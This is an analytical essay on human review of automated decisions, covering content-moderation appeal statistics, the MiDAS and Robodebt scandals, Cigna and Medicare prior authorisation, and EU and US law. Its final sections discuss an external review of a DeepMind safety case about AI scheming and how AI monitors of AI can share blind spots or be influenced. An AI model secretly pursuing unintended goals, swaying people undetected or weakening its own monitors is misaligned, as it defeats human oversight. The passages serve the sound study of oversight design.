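The 43% figure depends on how platforms label their own decisions. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, compared the database with the platforms' separate reports for the second half of 2025, the first to follow a common EU template. X labelled almost all its decisions as not automated, although it made them almost instantly. Facebook and Instagram labelled none as fully automated, but their reports described extensive automation.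 In the first half of 2025, software made 19.3 million of Facebook's 23.8 million removals of ordinary posts in the EU, according to Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025).

TikTok automates even more. Social Media Today reports that it removed about 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review. Its EU moderation staff fell from 6,354 in October 2024 to 3,738.

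The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users appealed against 165 million decisions in the first two years of the Digital Services Act (DSA), and that platforms reversed 30% of them. For the second half of 2025, Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* calculates a reversal rate of 39.1% across 45.3 million complaints with a published outcome. TikTok reversed 46.2% and YouTube 9.6%. Maynard calls the reversal rate the closest thing the DSA offers to a self-graded error rate, but YouTube's low figure could mean that its removals are accurate, that many of its users send appeals with no merit, or that its reviewers rarely change their minds. YouTube also issued 1.5 million suspensions for unfounded complaints in those six months, which may discourage some users with a good case from appealing.

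Facebook's figures for the first half of 2025 show that the success rate of appeals can differ greatly from the share of removals that the platform reverses.

| Reason for removal | Removals appealed | Appeals upheld | Removals reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 2.6% | 94% | 2.5% |
| Adult nudity | 14% | 55% | 7.6% |
| Spam | 3.6% | 27% | 1.0% |
| Bullying and harassment | 23% | 17% | 4.0% |
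| All reasons | 9.5% | 35% | 3.3% |

A very high share of appeals against Facebook's cybersecurity removals succeeded, compared with a fairly low share for bullying. However, a larger share of all bullying removals was reversed. Neither column gives the error rate, because almost nobody contested the cybersecurity removals. The shares are approximate because some appeals concern posts that Facebook removed in an earlier period.

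Meta publishes a better-matched figure, the share of a half-year's automatic actions that it had reversed by one month after the half-year ended. The share was 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram combined, but for ordinary Facebook posts it ranged from 5.9% in Slovenian to 23.1% in Italian and 24.7% in Maltese. Meta cautions that some restored posts did break the rules and that some mistakes are never restored. But if nine in ten of the Italian reversals corrected real errors, at least about 21% of the automatic removals in Italian were wrong.

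The same reasoning raises a question about TikTok's report that 97.6% of its automated removals were correct. Trujillo and colleagues count 259 million actions that TikTok took on its own initiative under its rules in the second half of 2025. An error rate of 2.4% would mean 6.2 million errors, but TikTok reversed about 7.1 million decisions after complaints. The complaints may include decisions from earlier months and posts that TikTok had refused to remove, so the discrepancy does not prove the accuracy figure wrong, but an auditor could investigate it.

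Platforms also report how much forbidden content their software catches, and these figures are even harder to interpret. Facebook reported 52%. YouTube reported 0.15% for users' content and 99.96% for advertisements. YouTube's two figures are so far apart that they probably don't measure the same thing.

### Appeals outside the platform

A user who loses an appeal to a platform can go to an independent dispute body, whose decisions are not binding. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers about 10,300 decisions by one such body between April 2025 and March 2026. Where its staff could examine the content, they disagreed with the platform in 59% of cases. They overturned 52% of the removals and 63% of the decisions to leave up reported content.

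But in 7,378 cases the platform did not supply the content, so the centre decided for the user by default. Counting those cases as wins raises the users' success rate from 59% to 88%. Default decisions probably also explain much of the 85.5% success rate that Maynard found for all such bodies in the second half of 2025. When a user wins by default, the centre has not reviewed the content, and the platform might not restore anything.

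People who lose a whole account fare worst. The centre received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspensions but could review fewer than 150, and it overturned about a third of the suspensions it reviewed. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta does not let users challenge moderation decisions effectively, according to EU Reporter's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025).

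### Meta's move from people to software

In January 2025, Meta announced that it would allow more speech and remove less content by mistake. Its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) later stated that people had posted hundreds of billions of items worldwide in three months and that Meta had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of them. If people posted 200 billion items, that could still mean almost 200 million wrong removals.

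Meta has since given software more of the work that people did. In May 2025, WYSU's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (2025) reported that the company planned to automate the reviews that check new features for privacy and safety risks before launch. These reviews are system oversight, and a mistake in one can affect every user of a feature. In *Does Meta Care About User Safety?*, written for the privacy group EPIC, Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji (2025) argue that software trained on old reviews will repeat the company's past judgements and overlook new kinds of risk. The second part of this objection is weaker than the first, since a current AI model may well suggest risks that a hurried employee would miss. But if Meta approved risky products in the past, a model that imitates those approvals will do the same.

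In March 2026, Meta said it would rely less on the outside firms that supply many of its moderators. It argued that software is better suited to repetitive reviews of graphic content and to areas such as scams and drug sales, where offenders keep changing their methods. The company told RTÉ and other media that AI "doesn’t replace human judgment". According to MediaPost's *Meta To Rely More Heavily On AI For Content Moderation*, people will still make the most consequential decisions, such as those about appeals over disabled accounts and reports to the police.

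heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*, citing the Financial Times, reports that language models have replaced half of all requests for human review and that Meta plans to raise that share to nine in ten for some types of content by the end of 2026. Meta's EU moderation staff fell from about 7,700 to about 5,900 between two reports in 2026, according to Social Media Today.

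Having people review account appeals is practical, even on a large platform. Facebook closed 108.7 million accounts in the EU in the first half of 2025, 97% of them automatically, and received 3.8 million appeals. At five minutes per appeal, about 220 people working eight-hour shifts every day could review them all. Reviewing every closure at the same rate would take about 6,300 people, more than Meta's entire EU moderation staff. If software also decided the appeals, it might repeat the mistakes that led to them. The Trust & Safety Professional Association notes that platforms usually automate appeals and quality checks less than other work for this reason.

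### Michigan's fraud software

In October 2013, the US state of Michigan began using software called MiDAS to detect unemployment benefit fraud. Until then, staff had investigated suspicious claims before accusing anyone. MiDAS compared claimants' records with information from employers, sent a questionnaire when they did not match, and could classify a claim as fraudulent without any employee reading the case.

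The software itself caused some of the mismatches. When an employer reported a worker's pay for a three-month period, MiDAS could spread it evenly over all the weeks. Someone who earned $6,000 in the first half, lost the job and then claimed benefits would appear to have earned money while unemployed.

Claimants had about ten days to answer the questionnaires, many of which went to online accounts that people had stopped checking once their benefits ended. The system treated silence as grounds for a fraud finding. The state could then demand the benefits back with a penalty of four times the amount, and take the money from wages and tax refunds. Appeals did not protect some people, because they learned of the accusation only when the state took their money, after the deadline to contest it.

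Lawyers for the claimants noticed the pattern, and a federal lawsuit in 2015 led the state to re-examine its findings. Robert Charette reported the results in the magazine *IEEE Spectrum* in 2018:

| How the state made the fraud finding | Cases | Share that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software with some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

That is about 44,000 false accusations. The lower error rate in the second row suggests that people helped, though they may have handled different kinds of cases. Even with people involved, 44% of the accusations were false, which is still terrible. In 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a class action.

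### Robodebt

Australia made a similar mistake on a larger scale. From 2015, its welfare agency compared the income people had reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. If the two did not match, the scheme that became known as Robodebt divided the annual income by 26 and assumed people had earned that amount every fortnight.

Australia's tax year starts in July. Suppose a student earned A$26,000 between July and December, then lost the job and claimed benefits from January to June, correctly reporting no income in that period. Averaging the year's income over 26 fortnights would assign A$1,000 to each of the 13 fortnights on benefits, and the agency would demand repayment of benefits the student was entitled to.

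Officials had previously used such mismatches as leads and asked employers for payslips before deciding whether somebody owed money. Robodebt removed that check, so recipients had to prove the agency wrong, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. Reviews rose from about 20,000 a year to about 20,000 a week. Unlike many people in Michigan, most recipients knew they had received a demand, but they could not easily see how the agency had calculated it or find the documents to refute it.

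Some people appealed and won. In 2017, a member of the appeals tribunal, Terry Carney, ruled in several cases that averaging alone could not establish a debt. The government did not challenge those rulings in court. It corrected the debts in those cases but kept sending others calculated in the same way for more than two years.

The government conceded in a Federal Court case in November 2019 that a debt based on averaging was unlawful. When the court approved a settlement in 2021, it said the government had claimed A$1.76 billion in unlawful debts from about 433,000 people, of whom about 381,000 had paid A$751 million. A royal commission concluded in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". It also heard from the families of people who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

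### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

A person may also remain in the process without reviewing anything. In March 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported on a system at the American health insurer Cigna that compared patients' diagnoses with lists of tests and treatments the company considered suitable. If they did not match, the system prepared a refusal for a doctor to sign. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

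At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 refusals take 100 hours of doctors' time. Nobody can open a patient's file that quickly, let alone judge whether a test was necessary, so the doctors reviewed the refusals in name only. An internal document estimated that 5% of patients would appeal.

Cigna replied that the system was a simple sorting tool, not AI, that sped up payment for routine and mostly inexpensive procedures. It also pointed out that the patients had already received their treatment. The harm was therefore a bill rather than a missed treatment, but the doctors' signatures still did not represent a medical judgement. If Cigna had openly let software refuse the claims, patients would have known that no doctor had considered their case.

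### Medicare's WISeR pilot

In January 2026 Medicare, the US public health insurance programme, began a six-year pilot called WISeR in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the Medicare Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model* (2025) describes it as one of the largest expansions of prior authorisation in traditional Medicare. Prior authorisation means that, before treating a patient, a doctor asks whether the insurer will pay. The pilot covers more than a dozen services that the government considers prone to overuse or fraud, such as steroid injections for back pain.

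1. The doctor sends the patient's details and the reasons for the treatment to a private company that Medicare has hired for that state.
2. The company's AI assesses the request and may approve it.
3. If the AI would refuse it, a clinician at the company has to review the refusal.
4. The company should answer within 72 hours. The doctor can resubmit a refused request.

Knowles (2026), in *AI is now deciding who gets healthcare in 6 US states*, describes Keith Magnuson, an 83-year-old former climber in Seattle with a painful spinal condition. The pilot program three times refused a steroid injection that was part of his planned treatment, even after his doctors sent more documents. Magnuson was outraged to learn that AI had made the decision. Under the program's rules, a clinician should have reviewed each refusal, but a patient cannot tell whether the review took 20 minutes or 1.2 seconds.

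The digital rights group EFF sued for official records and published about 1,000 pages of them. They show that two of the companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of these, Virtix, refused more than it approved. Many answers took longer than 72 hours, and one request went unanswered for 83 days. Innovaccer, the company for Ohio, warned before the launch that its software was not ready and that it would approve every request until it was. This was a sensible temporary decision for patients, but it defeated the purpose of the pilot.

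The number of refusals does not show how many were wrong. Medicare chose these services because it believed doctors overuse them, and government advisers have estimated that the programme spent up to $5.8 billion on care of minimal benefit in 2022, so some refusals will have spared patients a useless procedure. Medicare could find out how many by asking independent doctors to review a random sample of refusals with the full medical records. Medicare had not released comprehensive data on the pilot by June 2026, according to the DelBene letter.

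Patients who eventually get approval can still suffer from the wait. Doctors in Ohio told Medicare about patients crying in pain, and the *Snapshot Report* from Sen. Cantwell's office reports longer waits in Washington State, based on data from 16 hospitals there. These sources have reason to dislike the pilot, but the companies' own response times support their accounts.

The companies also have a financial reason to refuse. Medicare pays them for the spending they prevent, except when a refusal is reversed on appeal, and poor scores for accuracy and speed reduce their payment by only 5–10%. If a company wrongly refuses 1,000 requests and 5% of the refusals are reversed on appeal, it loses its payment for 50 and keeps at least 90% of its payment for the other 950. Paying the companies according to the results of a random audit would remove most of the reward for wrongful refusals.

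### What the law counts as human review

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply when a contract requires such a decision, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. European data protection authorities advised in 2018 that token human involvement does not count. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data, which a doctor who signed a refusal every 1.2 seconds almost certainly could not do.

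SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave a woman a poor score, and a lender refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that the lender made the decision. In December 2023, the EU's highest court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. An organisation therefore can't escape Article 22 by adding an employee who nearly always follows the software.

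Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies earlier, when a company designs a high-risk system. The design must allow the people overseeing the system to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret and override its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A system like MiDAS would count as high-risk because it decides on public benefits. The Act's list of high-risk uses also covers risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, but it does not name insurance claims or content moderation.

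These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until then, someone in the EU who loses a benefit because of software has to rely mainly on the GDPR and national law.

For moderation, Article 20 of the DSA requires platforms to decide complaints under the supervision of qualified staff and not solely by automated means. Meta reports a median of 0.9 hours to decide a complaint about Facebook or Instagram. This includes any time in a queue, so it does not show how long a person spent on the case. It also does not show how much of the decision that person made.

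Several US states have written rules specifically for doctors who review insurance refusals:

| State | What the rule requires |
|---|---|
| California, since 2025 | A doctor or other qualified health professional decides whether care is medically necessary, based on the patient's own history and circumstances |
| Texas, since September 2025 | An automated system may not make a refusal, even in part |
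| Arizona, since July 2026 | The insurer's medical director reviews each refusal on medical grounds, using independent judgement and not relying solely on anyone else's recommendation |

Of the three rules, Arizona's comes closest to describing what went wrong at Cigna. None sets a minimum time per case, so a regulator who suspects rubber-stamping would need the insurer's records of which files each doctor opened and for how long. State insurance rules do not govern traditional Medicare, a federal programme. Privately insured patients in Arizona may therefore have a legal right to a doctor's independent judgement, but Medicare patients there in the WISeR pilot depend on the terms of a federal contract.

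## The arguments for and against keeping human review

Arizona's rule on insurance refusals is based on the assumption that a doctor's independent judgement protects patients. Some critics doubt that human review protects people and argue that it can leave them worse off. They mostly object to reviewing individual cases, and still want operators to test and audit their software.

### People make different mistakes

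Human review helps only when the reviewer correctly judges a case that the software got wrong, so the argument for it assumes that people and software fail on different cases. Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers counts against this assumption, because the testers did even worse than usual on the dangerous commands that the automated check had missed.

However, the testers had little information that the software lacked. The law review article *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) describes the case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was denied housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake was discovered only because one conscientious person looked into the result. Before Robodebt, Australian officials similarly asked employers for payslips. The argument for human review is strong when reviewers can gather new evidence, but much weaker when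 they only reread the information the software used.

### Situations nobody planned for

Another argument for review is that rules cannot cover every circumstance, so somebody must be able to depart from them. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, explains that this is why judges and social workers have discretion. Huq adds that lawmakers can leave a law's aims partly open when a human makes the decisions, whereas a machine-learning tool needs a fully specified goal.

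Huq was writing about software that uses past data to predict an outcome, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. A current language model can read an unusual letter and respond to a circumstance that no programmer listed, though it may respond badly, as a person may.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes two accidents in which people made an unexpected situation worse. In 1979, operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant thought the reactor had too much cooling water when it had too little, and shut off emergency pumps that had started automatically. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 and its autopilot stopped working. A pilot raised the nose when he should have lowered it, and 228 people died.

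In both accidents, the equipment misled the people in charge. The plant's control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level. On the aircraft, the stall warning stopped when the nose was so high that the computer rejected the reading as invalid, and it came back whenever a pilot began to lower the nose, which was the correct response. Airline pilots handle many other malfunctions well, but they have practice, instruments and direct control. A reviewer who sees only a recommendation and two buttons is much less likely to recognise a situation the designers did not foresee.

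### A right to a human decision

Many people feel that a serious decision needs a person who can answer for it and listen to objections. Article 22 of the GDPR gives this idea legal force in Europe. In the United States, Wisconsin's highest court ruled in 2016 that a computer's risk score cannot be the deciding factor in whether an offender can be safely supervised in the community.

Huq examines four possible grounds for a general right to a human decision and rejects them all.

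1. **Accuracy.** Where people and software can do the same task, software often makes fewer errors overall.
2. **Being heard.** People may want to take part in the decision and give their reasons. But defendants usually speak through lawyers, officials can be as hard to understand as software, and a hurried official's judgement can be humiliating.
3. **Individual treatment.** Software may judge people by statistics about others. A penalty based only on such statistics deters nobody, because it does not depend on what the person did. Huq replies that deterrence is the state's interest rather than the individual's, and that human officials do not always have individual evidence either.
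4. **Wider effects.** Automation may make officials complacent and powerful organisations stronger. Huq thinks that audits and direct limits on power would work better than waiting for individuals to use a right.

Huq instead proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision," which would require sound training data and performance that meets common industry standards. Huq still thinks software should not decide ethical questions or cases with too little historical data.

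The law professor Cary Coglianese supports Huq in The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, and points out that people can wait years for some human decisions. Coglianese also cites eBay's automated tool for settling disputes, whose users are more likely to return than customers who have never had a dispute. This is weak evidence that people like having disputes settled automatically, because frequent shoppers are more likely both to have a dispute and to come back.

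Other scholars think that accuracy is the wrong focus. Solove and Matsumi (2023) argue in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations, which arguments about flawed human judgement overlook. Tasioulas (2023) makes a narrower argument in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, that the debate about replacing judges has concentrated on whether decisions are correct and neglected whether anyone can explain them and answer for them. He does not conclude that AI could never properly replace a judge.

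Evidence about accuracy cannot settle this objection, because an applicant who is correctly refused may still have nobody who must explain the decision. Huq can reply that overloaded offices treat people just as badly. That is a good reason to improve the offices, but it does not show that software can be held accountable for a decision.

An automated system can make the first decision and still leave people the right to object. *The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) proposes a right to challenge AI decisions, modelled on due process, alongside broader regulation. *The Right to a Human Decision* (Adam-Prassl, 2026) concludes that the existing European right has failed to ensure accuracy or protect dignity, and that the law needs other ways to support human agency. A right to challenge decisions suits a high-volume service because people need to review only the contested cases,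 but like other appeals, it misses mistakes that nobody notices.

### Learning from individual cases

An organisation that stops reading cases may not notice a new kind of failure, such as the sycophancy that OpenAI's automated tests missed. But it can learn of such failures from a random sample of cases and from complaints. This argument therefore justifies a permanent budget for reading cases, but not a requirement that a person approve every decision.

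Careless review may also affect later models. Developers often train models on human feedback, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* warns that this could create a feedback loop. If tired reviewers approve bad actions and a developer trains the next model on those approvals, that model may learn that the actions were acceptable.

### Cost and delay

The simplest argument against human review is that reviewers catch too few rare errors to justify the expense. In the example service, this holds when they check randomly chosen uses, but not when they check the filtered queue.

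Human review can also delay or prevent the use of a better automated system. Huq describes how Flint, Michigan, used highly effective software to identify defective water pipes. In 2018, under pressure from residents, the city went back to human decisions, which had a far lower hit rate. Digging up sound pipes makes households with defective ones wait longer.

But this argument depends on first showing that the software is better, and early human review is one way to find out whether it is.

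Faster review can also become superficial. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) describes a plan in Nevada for AI to recommend rulings on unemployment claims, based on hearing transcripts and other evidence. A human referee would review each recommendation, with the aim of cutting the process from three hours to five minutes. People without wages would benefit greatly from faster rulings, but five minutes is not long enough to read a long transcript. A referee who agrees signs the decision, while one who disagrees has to revise it, and the agency then investigates the discrepancy. These investigations could expose faults in the software, but the extra work also gives referees a reason to agree.

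### False assurance and misplaced blame

Green surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms, 23 of them proposed or enacted laws. The GDPR is one of them. Canada requires a person to make the final decision when federal agencies use high-risk AI. Washington State requires "meaningful human review" of some decisions based on facial recognition. Green's criticism of such policies has three steps:

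1. The policies permit risky software on the condition that a person oversees its decisions.
2. Most research suggests that people cannot reliably do this.
3. The policies therefore give false reassurance, and allow agencies and suppliers to shift the blame for harm to frontline staff.

The second step is well supported, but an unreliable check can still be useful. Radiologists who miss 30% of planted cancers still find 70%. The danger is greatest when an agency treats the check as a reason to accept worse software. Green is particularly concerned with courts and welfare offices, where some algorithms have had high error rates. Rare errors are probably even harder to catch. According to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), Green has similarly criticized the oversight of Gmail's spam protection, where reviewers have many cases and little time.

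Green does not want to leave the software unsupervised, and would require an agency to justify its choice of software in writing and provide evidence that any proposed human oversight works. The agency could use the software only after public review and approval. An agency that lacks this evidence at the start could get some from a small trial with planted errors. For now, policymakers often skip this step. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, writes that a human in the loop is quickly becoming the default safeguard in US government.

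Elish calls a person who takes the blame for a system they barely control a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the operator absorbs blame and protects the technology's reputation. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was looking down. Investigators found that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and that Volvo's built-in safety features were disabled while Uber's software was driving. Before those findings came out, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges. The driver was partly to blame, but others had more control over how the car behaved.

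People do not always blame the operator when an automated system fails. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and newspapers blamed the computer. The technicians could not see the malfunction, and by the time the public heard about it, investigators had spent months on the case and traced the fault to the manufacturer.

Gaube and colleagues warn that oversight creates an illusion of human control when it gives people responsibility without the power to prevent harm. An operator can test for this by asking whether the reviewer could have recognised the failure and stopped it in time. If not, the operator should give the reviewer more time, information or authority, or remove the reviewer and take responsibility openly.

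### Whether beating the human failure rate is enough

Clerks who made one mistake in 10,000 cases would fail 100 times as many people as the example service. This is a strong reason to prefer the service, but the comparison doesn't account for who is harmed or how badly.

A clerk would have correctly served almost all of the 1,000 people the service fails each day. If clerks and software fail independently, a clerk would have failed only one in 10,000 of them, or one person every ten days. The overlap would be larger if both struggle with the same difficult cases. A victim who complains that a person would not have made this mistake is therefore probably right, even though the service is 100 times safer than clerks. The complaint is a good reason for the operator, which saves money by replacing clerks, to compensate the victims, but it is a poor reason to bring the clerks back.

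Most of the new victims may also belong to one group. Huq considers this serious when the errors reinforce existing inequality, but warns that different measures of fairness conflict. Suppose a benefit agency's fraud detector has a false alarm rate of 5% and a miss rate of 20% for each of two groups of 10,000 people.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People committing fraud | 2,000 | 1,000 |
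| Fraudsters flagged | 1,600 | 800 |
| Innocent people flagged | 400 | 450 |
| Share of flagged people who are innocent | 20% | 36% |

The detector flags innocent people at the same rate in both groups, but its flags are wrong much more often in group B, where 36% are mistaken. To lower that share to 20% without missing more fraud, the agency would have to cut group B's false alarm rate to 2.2%, less than half of group A's. Replacing the software with clerks would not remove this conflict, and if the clerks were less accurate, they would make more errors.

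Some harms would be very unlikely without automation. A confused clerk might miscalculate a few hundred debts, but hundreds of thousands of people received unlawful demands under Robodebt. A fair comparison should therefore include the worst plausible day or year as well as the average failure rate.

A service can also have a lower failure rate than clerks and still make as many mistakes in total. If clerks could process only 10 million cases a day, they would make 1,000 mistakes. The service makes the same number in a billion cases, because its failure rate is 100 times lower but its volume is 100 times higher. Total failures rise whenever volume grows by a larger factor than the failure rate falls.

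Whether that growth is good depends on what the system does. If the extra 990 million uses give people medical advice they would otherwise have gone without, the same number of failures comes with far more benefit. If they are debt demands or police searches, the growth may be harmful. Huq notes that automation makes state power easier to use, and that requiring a human decision slows its use. With armed drones, for example, that delay could be a reason to keep a person involved even if they made no fewer mistakes than the software.

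Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, and EASA asks for evidence that safety would not fall before it allows one pilot to fly alone. Comparisons like these help to decide whether software should replace people, but not whether people should review the software, because the break-even formula does not include the human failure rate. If a $2 review avoids an average loss of $573, it is worth doing whether the clerks were better or worse than the software.

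### The external review of a Google DeepMind safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind published one for Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues examined it over three months in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026).

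DeepMind argued that ordinary oversight prevents all but the most skilled employees from causing severe harm. A misaligned model under similar oversight would therefore need exceptional stealth to cause such harm, and tests suggested that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked it.

The reviewers objected that DeepMind had not shown that ordinary oversight works so well, even for people. They cited the faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024, which crashed 8.5 million computers, and the Knight Capital disaster. Both required only access to an important system and a failure of ordinary controls, not stealth. CrowdStrike is the better example because the reviewers defined severe financial harm as losses above $1 billion, and Knight lost less than half of that.

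They also argued that AI is harder to oversee than employees are. A model may produce more work than people can review, and many copies with the same weights may make the same mistake at once. In DeepMind's tests, models swayed people's decisions 35–56% of the time without detection. If a company also uses AI to write the monitors and logging systems that later oversee AI, a flaw in the model could weaken the safeguards against it.

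DeepMind had acknowledged several of these problems. The reviewers had limited contact with the company and could not tell whether it had used the safety case to decide whether to deploy the model. They claimed only that the published argument failed to rule out severe harm, not that the model would cause it. Their objection applies to any operator who assumes that methods for supervising staff will work for software that produces far more than staff do.

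### AI reviewing AI

When there are too few people to review every case, a second AI system can review the first one's work cheaply enough to cover them all. Suppose an AI reviewer costs a tenth of a cent per use and catches 90% of the example service's failures. If each failure causes $10,000 in losses, the reviewer would cost $1 million a day and prevent $9 million in daily losses.

But the AI reviewer would also need a very low false alarm rate. If it blocked one in 1,000 good decisions, and each block did $10 of harm, the blocks would cost another $10 million a day and the reviewer would do more harm than good. At one in 100,000, they would cost only $100,000 a day.

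The reviewer must also be able to recognise the first system's failures. Two copies of the same model may share a blind spot, such as a misunderstanding of a rule. The table assumes that each AI reviewer catches 90% of the failures it can recognise, and that two reviewers have the same blind spots but otherwise miss cases independently.

| Share of failures in the shared blind spot | Failures left after one AI reviewer | Failures left after two |
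|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 10 |
| 50% | 550 | 505 |
| 90% | 910 | 901 |

If reviewers of the same kind share a large blind spot, adding more of them achieves almost nothing. A model from another developer, trained on different data, might help more. A reviewer with access to different information, such as a customer's later complaint, might also help more. Operators should test a reviewer on real failures of the system it reviews, because a reviewer that catches 99% of artificial errors may catch far fewer real ones.

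Even that test can include only failures that somebody has already found. People therefore still need to read a random sample of the cases that both systems passed. They also need to hear objections, because the applicant needs a person who can answer for the decision, and a second AI does not provide one.

Finally, the system under review must not be able to influence its reviewer, which is why Anthropic hides its coding agent's explanations from the automated check. The circular dependence that Barrett and colleagues describe needs a different safeguard. If AI helps write the monitor, a person who understands the monitor should approve each change. A service with a billion uses a day might change its monitor only a few times a week, which would leave enough time to examine each change properly.
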